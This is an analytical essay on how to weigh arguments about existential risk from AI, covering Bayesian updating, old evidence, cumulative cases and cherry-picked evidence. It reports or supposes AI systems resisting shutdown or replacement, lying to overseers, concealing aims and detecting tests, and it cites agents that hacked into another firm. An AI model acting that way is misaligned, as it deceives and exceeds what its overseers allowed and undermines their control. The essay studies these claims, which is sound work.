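# Weighing arguments about catastrophic risk from advanced AI when the parties share few assumptions

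## The dispute, and the probability needed to follow it

Some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or control. "Catastrophe" alone is a broader term that also includes disasters that kill millions but from which humanity could recover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the worry about existential catastrophe to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and Alan Turing in 1950. The worry reached a wide audience in 2023, when hundreds of AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

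Informed people give very different estimates of the danger. In a 2023 survey of 1,321 AI researchers, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). In a similar survey in December 2024, a quarter of respondents answered 1% or lower and another quarter answered 25% or higher (Hanania, *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*). There are distinguished scientists among both the concerned, who think an existential catastrophe this century has a substantial probability, and the sceptical, who think the probability is very low.

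### Different questions

Part of the spread comes from people answering different questions. The 2023 survey asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic on aligning its systems with human values, put the chance of extinction alone at more than 10% within a decade, in a post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke instead of an irreversible loss of control. If everyone survived but had no say over the future, Christiano's fear would have come true without the extinction Hubinger was estimating.

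Probability estimates are higher for less severe outcomes. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. For 18 of those risks, they put the probability of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years above 10%. The examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single bad hurricane can cost more than $100 billion. Someone could accept all 18 estimates and still put the probability of human extinction at one in a thousand.

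Kasirzadeh lists four uses of the word "risk": an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. Someone who calls the risk from AI enormous may think the event is unlikely and be referring only to the size of the loss. Kasirzadeh also separates a sudden, decisive disaster from an accumulating one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken institutions until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Doubting the first kind doesn't commit someone to a position on the second.

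Dates matter as much. The 2023 question had none, but the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about a catastrophe before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors said 60–80%, others called the risk low, and a third group thought too little is known for any estimate. Someone who believes the danger is a steady 1% a year should, without changing her mind, put the probability at about 10% over the next decade, about 21% by 2050, and a little over half by 2100.

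The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional statement, so a reader can believe it while doubting that anyone will build such an AI soon. Suppose one person thinks very capable AI has a 10% chance of arriving this century and a 90% chance of killing everyone if it does, and another reverses the two figures. Both put the risk of extinction from such AI at 9%, but they disagree about how likely it is to arrive and how dangerous it would be. "Very capable" is also hard to define. Respondents to the 2024 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the 50% date for automating every occupation at 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The researchers who ran the survey are not sure why the gap is so wide.

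Separating the questions removes some disagreements, but it can't remove all of them. The 1,321 researchers surveyed in 2023 all read the same question, though each had to supply a date and a condition, and their answers still covered most of the scale.

### The two cases in outline

The main argument for high risk has four steps. First, companies will build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, because such systems would be very valuable. Second, these systems' goals will conflict at least partly with ours, because engineers train a neural network rather than write out its goals, and because high intelligence can go with any final goal, a claim philosophers call the orthogonality thesis. Third, a system with almost any goal will have an incentive to gain power, since resources and protection from shutdown help with nearly any goal. Even a machine that only aims to make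 paperclips would have a reason to stop people from turning it off. Fourth, people will fail to correct the system, either because it can already resist them or because they have come to depend on it. People concerned about this risk can point to early signs. The Los Angeles Times recalls that in the summer of 2026 about 700 AI agents inside the company OpenAI hacked into another firm to solve a problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has laid out the argument as a chain of premises with a probability for each.

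Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the focus on disobedient machines is misleading. He worries about what humans could do with superhuman scientific help. For example, a doomsday cult could ask for a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. If he is right, even perfectly obedient AI could lead to disaster, and a sceptic who refutes the second step above has addressed only one route to it.

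Sceptics' reasons are more varied. Many expect change to be slow, with small problems appearing first and institutions responding to them, as governments responded to the hole in the ozone layer with the Montreal Protocol. Nielsen regards this as the best reply to his own scenario, though he objects that it assumes capabilities will grow slowly enough for institutions to keep up. Others see obstacles to greater capability. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, grants that AI systems have produced impressive results in his field and that some now improve parts of their own machinery. He denies that this comes close to improvement that sustains itself without human direction, and compares it with the chemistry of life, where researchers can make many components of a cell but cannot assemble a living one. His doubt applies mostly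 to runaway self-improvement, and systems that people go on improving might still become dangerous. Other sceptics distrust long theoretical arguments in general. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims, often unsubstantiated, about futures that nobody can prove or disprove.

### Support short of proof

Bareis and colleagues are right that proof is unattainable, but an argument can be useful without being a proof. In a proof, true premises guarantee the conclusion, and no later discovery can change that. The premises of a non-demonstrative argument, if true, only make the conclusion more probable. An example is "Dark clouds are coming in from the west, so it will rain." If the wind turns, the conclusion loses its support, even though the clouds are as dark as before.

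Neither side's case about AI proves its conclusion, so the objection "You haven't proved it" doesn't weaken either case. We need to judge how much an argument should change a listener's confidence in its conclusion, and a little probability theory helps with that.

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. It need not rest on a count of past cases, and here it can't, because there are none. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain Their Case*, in International Business Times, reports two remarks that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, made to the BBC. He said that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, and also that 10% seemed not unreasonable. These remarks are consistent because the 10% is a measure of which way Hinton leans and how far, and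 he can hold that credence while thinking it shaky.

A prior is the credence someone holds in a claim before taking a given piece of evidence into account. The strength of the evidence is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 favours the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means the evidence is irrelevant, however striking it looks.

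Bayes's rule connects the two. It is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If the prior is 5%, the odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 19. That is a probability of 4/23, or about 17%.

Counting cases shows why this works. Suppose the claim is true in 5 of 100 situations that look alike at the start. The evidence turns up in 80% of the true cases and 20% of the false ones, so it is four times as likely when the claim is true. It therefore appears in 4 true cases and 19 false ones, and anyone who has seen it must be in one of those 23.

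The rule also shows how much the result depends on the starting point. The same evidence moves one person from 50% to 80% and another from 0.1% to about 0.4%. Both have correctly multiplied their odds by four. Moving someone from 5% to above 50% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio above 19, which is a high bar for any single argument about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

In this dispute, the likelihood ratio rarely comes from data. People judge it using background assumptions, which are beliefs that are not currently in dispute but that determine what they take a piece of evidence to show. Suppose you see a light in your neighbour's window at night and conclude that she is at home. You have assumed that no timer controls the lamp. If one does, the light would be on whether or not she was home, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and you have learned nothing about where she is. Two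 people could argue for some time about what the light shows before either thought to mention a timer.

### Where public debaters part

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for such unstated assumptions in public argument about AI. They used transcripts of 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews whose guests have included many prominent AI researchers and executives. Two language models separately broke what the speakers said into premises and conclusions, and a third reconciled the results. Where a stated premise did not lead to the conclusion on its own, the models added the missing premise, on the assumption that the speaker was trying to be coherent.

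The scheme covers definitional premises (what a term means), factual premises (what is or will be the case), causal premises (what leads to what) and moral or evaluative premises (what is good or bad). Truong and colleagues counted forecasts separately from facts about the present. They then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments on the same topic and looked for the first premise on which the two disagreed.

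On existential risk, 40.1% of the disagreements were about cause and effect, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about present facts, and 11.1% about values. The rest were about definitions. The causal disagreements were mostly about whether engineers can decide how an advanced system behaves, as optimists held, or whether it will develop properties its designers cannot anticipate, as pessimists expected. The forecasts also nearly always rested on unstated causal or definitional premises.

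Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and a prominent sceptic, is one of their examples. He told Fridman that general machine intelligence will arrive gradually, that intelligence brings no wish to dominate, and that people can control AI's behaviour through design. He added that jet engines became safe through decades of small improvements. To apply this to AI, he needs a further premise, which the models supplied, that AI safety will develop as safety did in other complex technologies. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who concluded on the same podcast that nobody can adequately control superintelligent AI, could accept everything LeCun said about jet engines and still hold that view.

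Differences in values account for only a small share of the disagreement, though each side sometimes suspects the other of not caring or of being motivated by money. Nielsen finds the suspicion about money too glib, because many of the people concerned about AI risk have passed up fortunes and the sceptics want to stay alive like everyone else. He too attributes the disagreement to sincere differences in assumptions.

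The percentages may be unreliable, because the podcast guests don't represent any particular group and what people say in an interview may differ from what motivates them. Truong and colleagues also mention earlier work, by a team that included Koçak, in which language models diagnosed the sources of conflict nearly as well as people did but attributed too much to causal disagreement. The same bias here would inflate the 40%, though it would have to be very large to hide a dispute that was really about values.

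## What a single argument adds

Most people who heard Yann LeCun say on the podcast that jet engines are safe already knew it, but some may reasonably have come away less worried about AI. Someone arguing for a conclusion can report a fact the listener didn't know, such as the result of an experiment. She can also draw out a consequence of what the listener already believes, as LeCun tried to do, or mention a possibility that had never occurred to the listener. Nielsen's example of an obedient AI in the hands of a doomsday cult may do this last thing for a reader who had thought only about disobedient machines.

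Bayes's rule handles new facts well. It has trouble with arguments that point out unnoticed consequences of existing beliefs or raise new possibilities, because it assumes a reasoner who already knows everything that follows from her beliefs and has considered every hypothesis from the start. Nobody is like that, and much of the argument about AI risk is of these two kinds.

### Consequences of what the listener already believes

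Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, raised the difficulty with examples from the history of science. In 1915 Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. The oddity plainly supported the theory, but Bayes's rule implies that it could not. Anyone already certain of a fact gives it a probability of 1 whether or not the theory is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her credence in the theory does not change.

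Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), traced it to the assumption that a rational person sees every logical consequence at once. Einstein already knew about the oddity in Mercury's orbit and discovered that his theory implied it. Garber proposed to treat "the theory implies this fact" as one more claim that a person can be unsure of and then learn. In his numerical example, a person gives 40% credence to the hypothesis, 40% to the claim that it implies the known fact, and 30% to both being true. When she learns that the implication holds, her credence in the hypothesis rises to 30/40, or 75%, although she has observed nothing new.

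Garber added the restriction that a theorist who built a hypothesis to fit a fact learns nothing when it fits. By the same reasoning, someone who devised a theory of AI risk with humanity's conquest of other species in mind can't count that conquest as confirmation.

Garber proved that learning of an implication can raise a credence without breaking the rules of probability, but he did not show when it should, or by how much. Glymour agreed that discovering the connection was what mattered, but replied that the interesting question is what sort of connection makes evidence bear on a theory, and that degrees of belief don't answer it. Hartmann and Fitelson, and separately Sprenger, later extended Garber's approach to theories that make the old fact likely without implying it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these extensions are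 either unsound or poorly motivated.

A listener can reasonably change her credence in response to an argument that contains no data, though there is no agreed formula for how much. Suppose she believes that future AI systems will pursue goals over long periods and that a system can't reach its goal once someone has switched it off. Then she hears that such a system would have a reason to avoid being switched off. Her credence in a catastrophe may rise if she had never put the two beliefs together, but it shouldn't change if she did so ten years ago. The same argument can therefore alarm a newcomer and not affect someone who has followed the debate for years, without either of them being unreasonable.

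### Possibilities the listener had not considered

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, writes that orthodox Bayesianism has no answer to how people should change their beliefs when they meet a new possibility. Aronowitz explains why in *The Problem of New Theories*. Ordinary updating removes the possibilities that the evidence has excluded and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they again add to 100%. A new possibility has no probability to scale up, because it was not among those considered before.

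The best-known proposal, reverse Bayesianism, is to give the new possibility some probability and keep the old ones in the same proportions. Suppose someone assigns 10% to a revolt by AI and 90% to everything going well, and then decides that Nielsen's scenario deserves 5%. Under this rule, she now assigns 9.5% to the revolt and 85.5% to the good outcome, still a ratio of one to nine.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), show that this can't be right in general. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't crossed your mind. An affair now seems less likely relative to their simply being friends, so the old proportions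 have changed, and rightly. The same could happen after a safety test. Someone reads that an AI model lied to its overseers and infers that it has aims of its own. A colleague points out that the model may have been imitating scheming machines from the fiction in its training data. The reader has learned nothing more about the test, but her inference is now weaker.

One precaution is to reserve some probability for "something else". Aronowitz objects that it is hard to say how much to reserve and that people often had no such category in mind beforehand. Even a rough reserve is useful in the AI dispute, though, because a person who hears ten new ways for things to go wrong and none for them to go right will otherwise raise her estimate of the risk just because of who she talks to.

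### Four kinds of argument about AI

The argument from the nature of goals, which rests on the orthogonality thesis and the usefulness of power, mostly works out what follows from those premises. The evidence it provides, in the Bayesian sense, is that such reasoning exists and that capable critics haven't broken it. The likelihood ratio of that evidence depends on how often reasoning of this kind survives criticism when its conclusion is false. A system can also have a use for power without seeking it. A chess program would play better with more computing power, but it never tries to get any. If the risk is low, we should expect systems far more capable than this to stay within their task too, even when outside resources would help. The OpenAI agents that hacked into another firm did the opposite. That counts against the low-risk view, though how much depends on how many other agents had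 the same opportunity and kept to their task.

The analogy with other species also relies on facts that everyone knows. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people decide, and the usual explanation is that people are cleverer. Machines cleverer than us might then decide what happens to us. The likelihood ratio depends on which human trait gave people control. The parallel is close if it was intelligence alone, but if it was intelligence together with drives that evolution gave us, LeCun can reply that machines will lack the drives. People also design machines and can test them before release, whereas gorillas never designed or tested people. If the risk is low, we should often see intelligence without control, and among people we do, since the cleverest person in a country seldom runs it. This is fairly weak evidence that the risk is low, because two people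 differ in intelligence far less than a person and a gorilla do.

Extrapolating a trend brings new facts, but its force depends on why the listener expected safety. Suppose AI systems keep improving quickly for another five years. That is almost certain if a catastrophe caused by very capable AI is coming soon. A sceptic who expects the technology to stall might give it a 50% chance if there is no catastrophe, so seeing it happen gives her a likelihood ratio of about 2 in favour of catastrophe. A sceptic who expects AI to be powerful and controllable might give it 95%, which makes her ratio barely above 1. If she is right, reliability should rise along with capability, and a graph of capability alone can't show whether it does.

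Experiments on current models are the easiest to misread, though they seem the most straightforward. Researchers might give a model a task, let it discover that its operators plan to replace it, and watch whether it interferes. If the probability of interference is 80% when the risk is high and 40% when it is low, seeing interference doubles the odds that the risk is high. The probability of no interference is then 20% when the risk is high and 60% when it is low, so seeing none cuts the odds to a third. Anyone who finds interference alarming must therefore find its absence reassuring. Suspecting that a well-behaved model is only hiding its intentions would make its behaviour less reassuring, but it can't make both results evidence of danger, because their probabilities add to 100% whether the risk is high or low.

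Those figures depend on how closely current models resemble later ones, and on how many set-ups the researchers tried before one produced the behaviour. If the risk is low, interference should become rarer with each generation of models, or vanish when the researchers reword the instructions. A decline could also mean that newer models detect tests. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare behaviour in obvious tests with behaviour in situations that look like ordinary use.

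### Raising a probability and making something probable

People who agree about how strong an argument is can still disagree about whether it succeeds, because they want different things from it. Swinburne (2004), in *The Existence of God*, separates two standards. The premises of a correct P-inductive argument make the conclusion more probable than not. For example, if 70% of the people in a district are Catholic and Doherty lives there, he is probably Catholic. The premises of a correct C-inductive argument need only add to the conclusion's probability. For example, if all of 100 ravens from different parts of the world are black, it becomes more likely that every raven that has ever lived was black, but perhaps still not likely.

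The second standard is easy to meet. The philosopher J. L. Mackie complained that an argument shows very little if it shows only that the universe's existence raises the probability of God. *Swinburne's Case for God* (2011) illustrates the complaint with a lottery. The argument "I bought a ticket, therefore I will win millions" meets the standard, because buying a ticket raises your chance of winning.

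The same quarrel occurs over AI. A concerned researcher describes an experiment and calls it evidence that AI could destroy humanity. A sceptic answers that it doesn't show that AI will destroy humanity. Both may be right. The experiment's likelihood ratio of 2 raises a starting probability of 5% to just under 10%. The researcher has met the C-inductive standard, since the evidence makes disaster more probable. The sceptic has pointed out that she hasn't met the P-inductive standard, which requires disaster to be more probable than not, but she never claimed to. People make the opposite mistake when they hear several arguments that each add a little and begin to talk as if disaster were the likely outcome. Checking whether the arguments together support that conclusion requires multiplying their likelihood ratios and allowing for overlap.

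Neither standard is quite right for deciding what to do. A 10% chance of extinction is well short of "more probable than not" but still a strong reason to act. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it needs to be to deserve serious attention. One objection is that a big enough imagined disaster would then justify forbidding almost anything. The paper replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. This reply works only for those who accept those probabilities, and many sceptics don't.

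Swinburne also holds that an argument is good, and not merely correct, only if the people who dispute its conclusion know its premises to be true. "If life is meaningful, God exists; life is meaningful; so God exists" is valid but useless against an atheist, who will reject one of its premises. "Any superintelligence we build will want something incompatible with our survival, and it will get what it wants" has the same defect when addressed to LeCun.

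### The chance that the argument is flawed

Suppose an argument appears to show that the risk is 90%. That figure holds only if the argument contains no serious mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the correction, in which X is the catastrophe and the vertical bar means "if":

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a listener gives the argument a 30% chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 90% if it is sound and 2% otherwise. Her overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.7, or about 28%. The 2% comes from everything else she believes. A listener who would otherwise put the risk at 20% reaches 41%, even with the same doubts about the argument. If a critic then finds a fatal error, the first listener returns to 2% and the second to 20%, rather than to zero, because the conclusion of a bad argument can still be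 true.

The correction also applies to reassuring arguments. If an argument puts the risk at one in a million but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the listener would put the risk at 1% if it were, the total risk is about 11 in a million, ten of which come from the possibility of error. In the original example from Ord and colleagues, a stated risk of one in a billion becomes just over one in a million. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to support a figure that low, even if the true risk is zero.

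Serious errors are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also examine the safety case for an earlier collider at Brookhaven, which used about 30 steps of reasoning to put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the case would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. The case did contain a flaw. It treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed the alternative. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion, so in this case the conclusion that the risk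 was low held even though the original argument was flawed.

Ord and colleagues look for errors in an argument's theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, and in the calculations. Arguments about AI contain few calculations, and their weak point is likely to be the theory. Lord Kelvin, for example, calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. His estimate left out heating by radioactive decay, which had not yet been discovered.

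According to Ord and colleagues, the correction matters most for very low estimates, and may change a risk of 10% only to 10.001%. This assumes that flaws are rare. Where the chance of a flaw is 70%, as in the first example, the correction is much larger, and it lowers high estimates too. Someone whose argument gives a risk of 99%, and who would say 20% if the argument were flawed, must be about 95% sure that it is sound to put the risk at 95%. If the stated figure already allows for doubtful premises, the chance of a flaw should cover only the mistakes that the figure leaves out, so that the same doubt is not counted twice.

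### Whether to discount theoretical arguments

The dispute is then largely about the value of P(sound). Many sceptics have a general policy of giving little weight to long theoretical arguments, including those they can't refute. This policy is more sensible than it sounds, because a sceptic who can't find a mistake may think she would probably miss it even if it were there. Suppose that people can construct a convincing argument for 60% of true claims about future technology and for 40% of false ones. Then a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and it moves someone from 5% to about 7%. There is also a selection effect. People who find the case for AI risk persuasive often spend years improving it, while those who don't are likely to work on something else, so the published case would grow more polished whether or not it was true.

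One reply from the concerned side is that sceptics rely on theory too. Expecting AI to become safe as jet engines did is an inference about an unfamiliar technology, and it depends on an unstated premise that nobody has tested. Someone who discounts all theory has to discount the theoretical reasons for calm as well as those for alarm, and has no data on superintelligence to replace them. This reply seems right to me only against sceptics who treat a very low estimate of the risk as the default.

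Another reply is that decisions can't wait for better evidence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned NASA before the launch that destroyed it, even though they had no large statistical trials to draw on. Risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. The comparison is imperfect because nobody has examined a superintelligence, whereas the engineers had examined damaged seals from earlier flights.

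The collider case suggests that it makes more sense for sceptics to discount the steps nobody has checked against observation than to discount an argument for its length. The safety argument at Brookhaven was itself a long piece of theory, so a blanket discount would have rejected it. It was credible because cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, many at much higher energies, and the Moon and the stars are still there. On this approach, sceptics would discount some steps in the main argument for high risk more than others. Engineers do train neural networks without writing out the networks' goals, but the claim that a system would conceal its aims until it was strong enough to win depends much more on extrapolation.

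The policy can be tested. Ord and colleagues suggest checking a theory of rare disasters against the smaller, more common ones it also predicts. Theorists who expect AI systems to seize power could predict which lesser misbehaviour the next generation of models will show and how often, and people who distrust the theory could do the same. If the theorists' predictions were clearly more accurate, the discount should shrink. The theorists would have to publish their predictions in advance and count the failures, because people remember successful predictions more readily than failed ones.

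A historical test would replace the invented 60% and 40% with measured figures. Researchers could collect old arguments about what other technologies would do, ask judges who don't know the outcomes to rate how convincing each argument is, and see how often the convincing ones were right. The results would depend heavily on which arguments the researchers collected, and they would have to leave out arguments about extinction. Every past argument that humanity was about to die out has proved wrong, but researchers could not have observed any other result, because they would not be alive if one had been right.

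## When several arguments point the same way

Few people base their view of AI risk on a single argument. A concerned researcher might cite machines' incentive to gain power, the fate of gorillas in a world run by a more intelligent species, and recent experiments, while a sceptic would cite other arguments. People tend to find their own arguments more convincing together than separately, but notice that none of the other side's arguments is conclusive by itself. Philosophers of religion have long debated collections of arguments like these, because there are many arguments for God's existence and few philosophers think any one of them settles the matter.

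### Cables and leaky buckets

The English theologian John Henry Newman argued in *An Essay in Aid of a Grammar of Assent* (1870) that people reach many of their firm beliefs by combining reasons that are each too weak alone. One of his examples is the belief that Great Britain is an island. Hardly any of his readers had sailed around it to check, but they had learned it as children, seen it on maps and never heard anyone question it, and the country's history made no sense without it. In a letter of 1864, Newman compared such reasoning to a cable, which can be as strong as an iron rod although each of its threads is weak. He thought that weighing the reasons took trained judgement, and that no formula could replace it.

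Antony Flew, then a prominent atheist philosopher, rejected this way of arguing in *God and Philosophy* (1966). He compared failed proofs to leaky buckets, ten of which hold no more water than one, and wrote that a failed proof isn't evidence for anything, either alone or combined with others.

Basil Mitchell replied in *The Justification of Religious Belief* (1973) that arguments which fail as proofs may still succeed as parts of one case, like the cases historians and literary critics make. He told a story about two explorers who find a hole in the ground. One thinks it looks odd, and the other thinks anything could have made it. They find smaller holes nearby and disagree about those too. Then, in a cave, they find fragments of a plan for a building, and the first explorer suggests that the holes held its posts. The holes were weak evidence of a building until the explorers had a plan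 to compare them with.

Swinburne answered Flew with the same image. If you jam leaky buckets together so that the holes in each one press against solid parts of the next, they will hold water. He pointed out that even in strict logic, two premises can establish together what neither establishes alone. For example, "All students have long hair" and "Smith is a student" together show that Smith has long hair. Unlike Newman and Mitchell, Swinburne put his case in terms of probability. According to *Science, Confirmation, and the Theistic Hypothesis*, he concluded that no single argument makes God's existence more probable than not, but that all of them together do.

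Flew's objection holds only for arguments with no force. Such an argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying the odds by 1 ten times leaves them unchanged. But ten independent arguments with a ratio of only 1.2 each have a combined ratio of about 6, which raises a prior of 5% to about 25%. Showing that an argument isn't a proof doesn't establish whether it has no force or only a little.

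The arguments about AI include both kinds. The orthogonality thesis, that high intelligence can go with any final goal, could be true even if engineers always gave their machines good goals, so on its own it has a ratio close to 1. It is useful mainly in combination with other premises, as in the example of Smith's hair, because it rules out the reply that a clever enough machine would automatically be kind. The incident in which 700 agents hacked into another firm is some evidence on its own, though not proof.

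*A 'cumulative case' for the existence of God?* (2017) accepts that a cumulative case, meaning one built from several arguments that are each insufficient alone, can be powerful. Its example is a murder trial in which the accused has no alibi, had the opportunity and a motive, left fibres from his clothing at the scene, was named by an eyewitness and confessed to a cellmate. The paper argues that much of what believers call a cumulative case is not one.

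### Multiplying the ratios

The rule for several arguments extends the rule for one:

new odds = old odds × first ratio × second ratio × third ratio, and so on

Five arguments that each double the odds of disaster together multiply them by 32, which raises a prior of 5% to 63%. Any one of the arguments alone would leave it below 10%. *Philosophical Gerrymandering and Cumulative Case Arguments For Theism* (2007) describes a murder that follows the same pattern, with eight clues and two possible explanations. No single clue makes either explanation more probable than not, but most of them slightly raise the probability of one, and together they make one of the explanations probable.

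You can multiply the ratios like this only if the arguments are conditionally independent, meaning that once you know whether the claim is true, learning about one argument gives you no information about the others. The fibres and the eyewitness in Jones's trial come close to meeting this condition. If he is innocent, the fibres must have reached the scene some other way and the witness must have made a mistake, and neither accident makes the other more likely. His opportunity and his lack of an alibi don't meet it. An innocent man who happened to be nearby and alone would have had the opportunity and no alibi, so counting both in full comes close to counting the same fact twice.

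Newman's reasons for believing that Britain is an island also overlap, since the schoolteacher probably learned it from a map. Newman's case is still overwhelming, because ferry passengers and naval captains didn't rely on the teacher.

Dependence between arguments can also make a case stronger. In Mitchell's story, the holes and the plan support the case more strongly together than the product of their separate ratios would suggest, because they fit each other. Whether multiplying overstates or understates a case depends on how the arguments are connected.

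### Arguments that share an assumption

Arguments about AI are often connected by an assumption they all need. Call it S. For the concerned, S might be that advanced AI systems will be strongly goal-directed, meaning that they will pursue lasting aims of their own across many situations instead of doing a task and stopping. Suppose a listener gives S a 30% chance, whether or not the risk is high, and hears of five alarming findings that bear on the risk only if S is true. If S holds, she expects each finding with probability 0.8 when the risk is high and 0.4 when it is low. If S fails, she expects each with probability 0.6 either way. The probability of seeing all five is then:

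if the risk is high: 0.3 × 0.8⁵ + 0.7 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.153

if the risk is low: 0.3 × 0.4⁵ + 0.7 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.058

The joint ratio is about 2.7, which raises her probability from 5% to about 12%. If she had taken S for granted, each finding would have had a ratio of 2, and her probability would have risen to 63%.

A sixth finding of the same kind would only raise her estimate from 12% to about 15%. Learning that S is true would raise it to 63%, and learning that S is false would return it to 5%. If she has a month to spend on the question, she should spend it investigating whether S is true.

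The five findings may also make her doubt S. She starts out thinking the risk is probably low, and if S held and the risk were low, there would be only about a 1% chance of seeing all five. She finds it easier to believe that the findings have nothing to do with the risk, so her credence in S falls from 30% to about 13%. This follows from the same rule that raised her estimate of the risk, though it may look like an excuse to someone on the other side.

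The overlap is worse when something else explains the findings equally well. Suppose AI models often imitate scheming machines from fiction, so that each alarming finding still has a probability of 0.8 if S is false. Because she began with a 70% credence in this innocent explanation, the five findings have a joint ratio of only 1.4, and even a hundred wouldn't raise it above 1.43.

Sceptics' arguments also share assumptions, the most common probably being that change will be gradual. If AI went from harmless to uncontrollable within a few months, the comparisons with jet engines and the Montreal Protocol would both lose their force. The same calculation applies in reverse. Five independent reassuring arguments with a ratio of one half each would lower a 5% risk to about 0.16%. If all five depend on gradual change, and the listener gives gradual change the same 30% probability that she gave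 S, they lower the risk only to about 2%.

| Argument | Points to | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Almost any goal gives a system a reason to gain power | High risk | Systems will have lasting goals |
| People decide what happens to gorillas | High risk | Systems will have lasting goals, and intelligence is what gave people control |
| Models interfere when their operators plan to replace them | High risk | Systems will have lasting goals, and current models resemble later ones |
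| A cult could ask an obedient AI for a deadly virus | High risk | AI will be superhuman at science, and nobody will block such requests |
| Jet engines became safe through small improvements | Low risk | Change will be gradual |
| Governments acted on the ozone hole | Low risk | Change will be gradual, and the damage will be visible |
| Tests before release will catch dangerous models | Low risk | Change will be gradual, and models behave in tests as they do in use |
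| Intelligence brings no wish to dominate | Low risk | Systems acquire only the drives that people build in |

Three of the four arguments for high risk depend on machines having lasting goals. Nielsen's argument about a doomsday cult does not, so it still applies for someone who thinks that machines will never have aims of their own. Three of the four arguments against high risk depend on gradual change, and the exception is LeCun's doubt that machines would wish to dominate, which still applies if progress is sudden. Each of these two arguments therefore adds more to its side than its place in the list suggests.

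### Evidence that someone has chosen

Five arguments can also be weaker evidence than they seem if someone picked them from a larger set. In a simple example, each of twenty relevant items, such as test results and reported incidents, has a 50% chance of looking alarming if the risk is high and a 30% chance if it is low, independently of the rest. An advocate presents five alarming ones. If the five had been drawn at random, their joint likelihood ratio would be about 12.9, enough to raise a listener's probability that the risk is high from 5% to 40%.

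But the advocate chose the five after looking through all twenty. If the listener knows only that, she has learned that at least five of the twenty looked alarming. The probability of that is 99.4% if the risk is high and 76% if it is low, so the ratio is about 1.3 and she should raise her probability of high risk to just over 6%. If she then asks about the other fifteen and hears that none was alarming, the full set favours low risk by about 12 to 1, because we would expect about ten alarming items if the risk were high and about six if it were low. With these figures, the full set favours high risk only if at least eight items are alarming.

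A sceptic can likewise pick five reassuring items from the same twenty. If five items drawn at random all turned out to be reassuring, they would favour low risk by about 5 to 1. But she could almost certainly find five reassuring items whichever side was right, so her finding them is almost no evidence of low risk. A debate in which each side presents its best five items should therefore barely change the audience's views, even if everything both speakers say is true.

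This can happen without anyone being dishonest. A safety researcher naturally writes up the set-up in which a model lied and leaves out the less interesting ones in which it didn't, just as a company publicises the tests its model passed. Readers also select when they remember an incident that alarmed them and forget the uneventful months before and after it.

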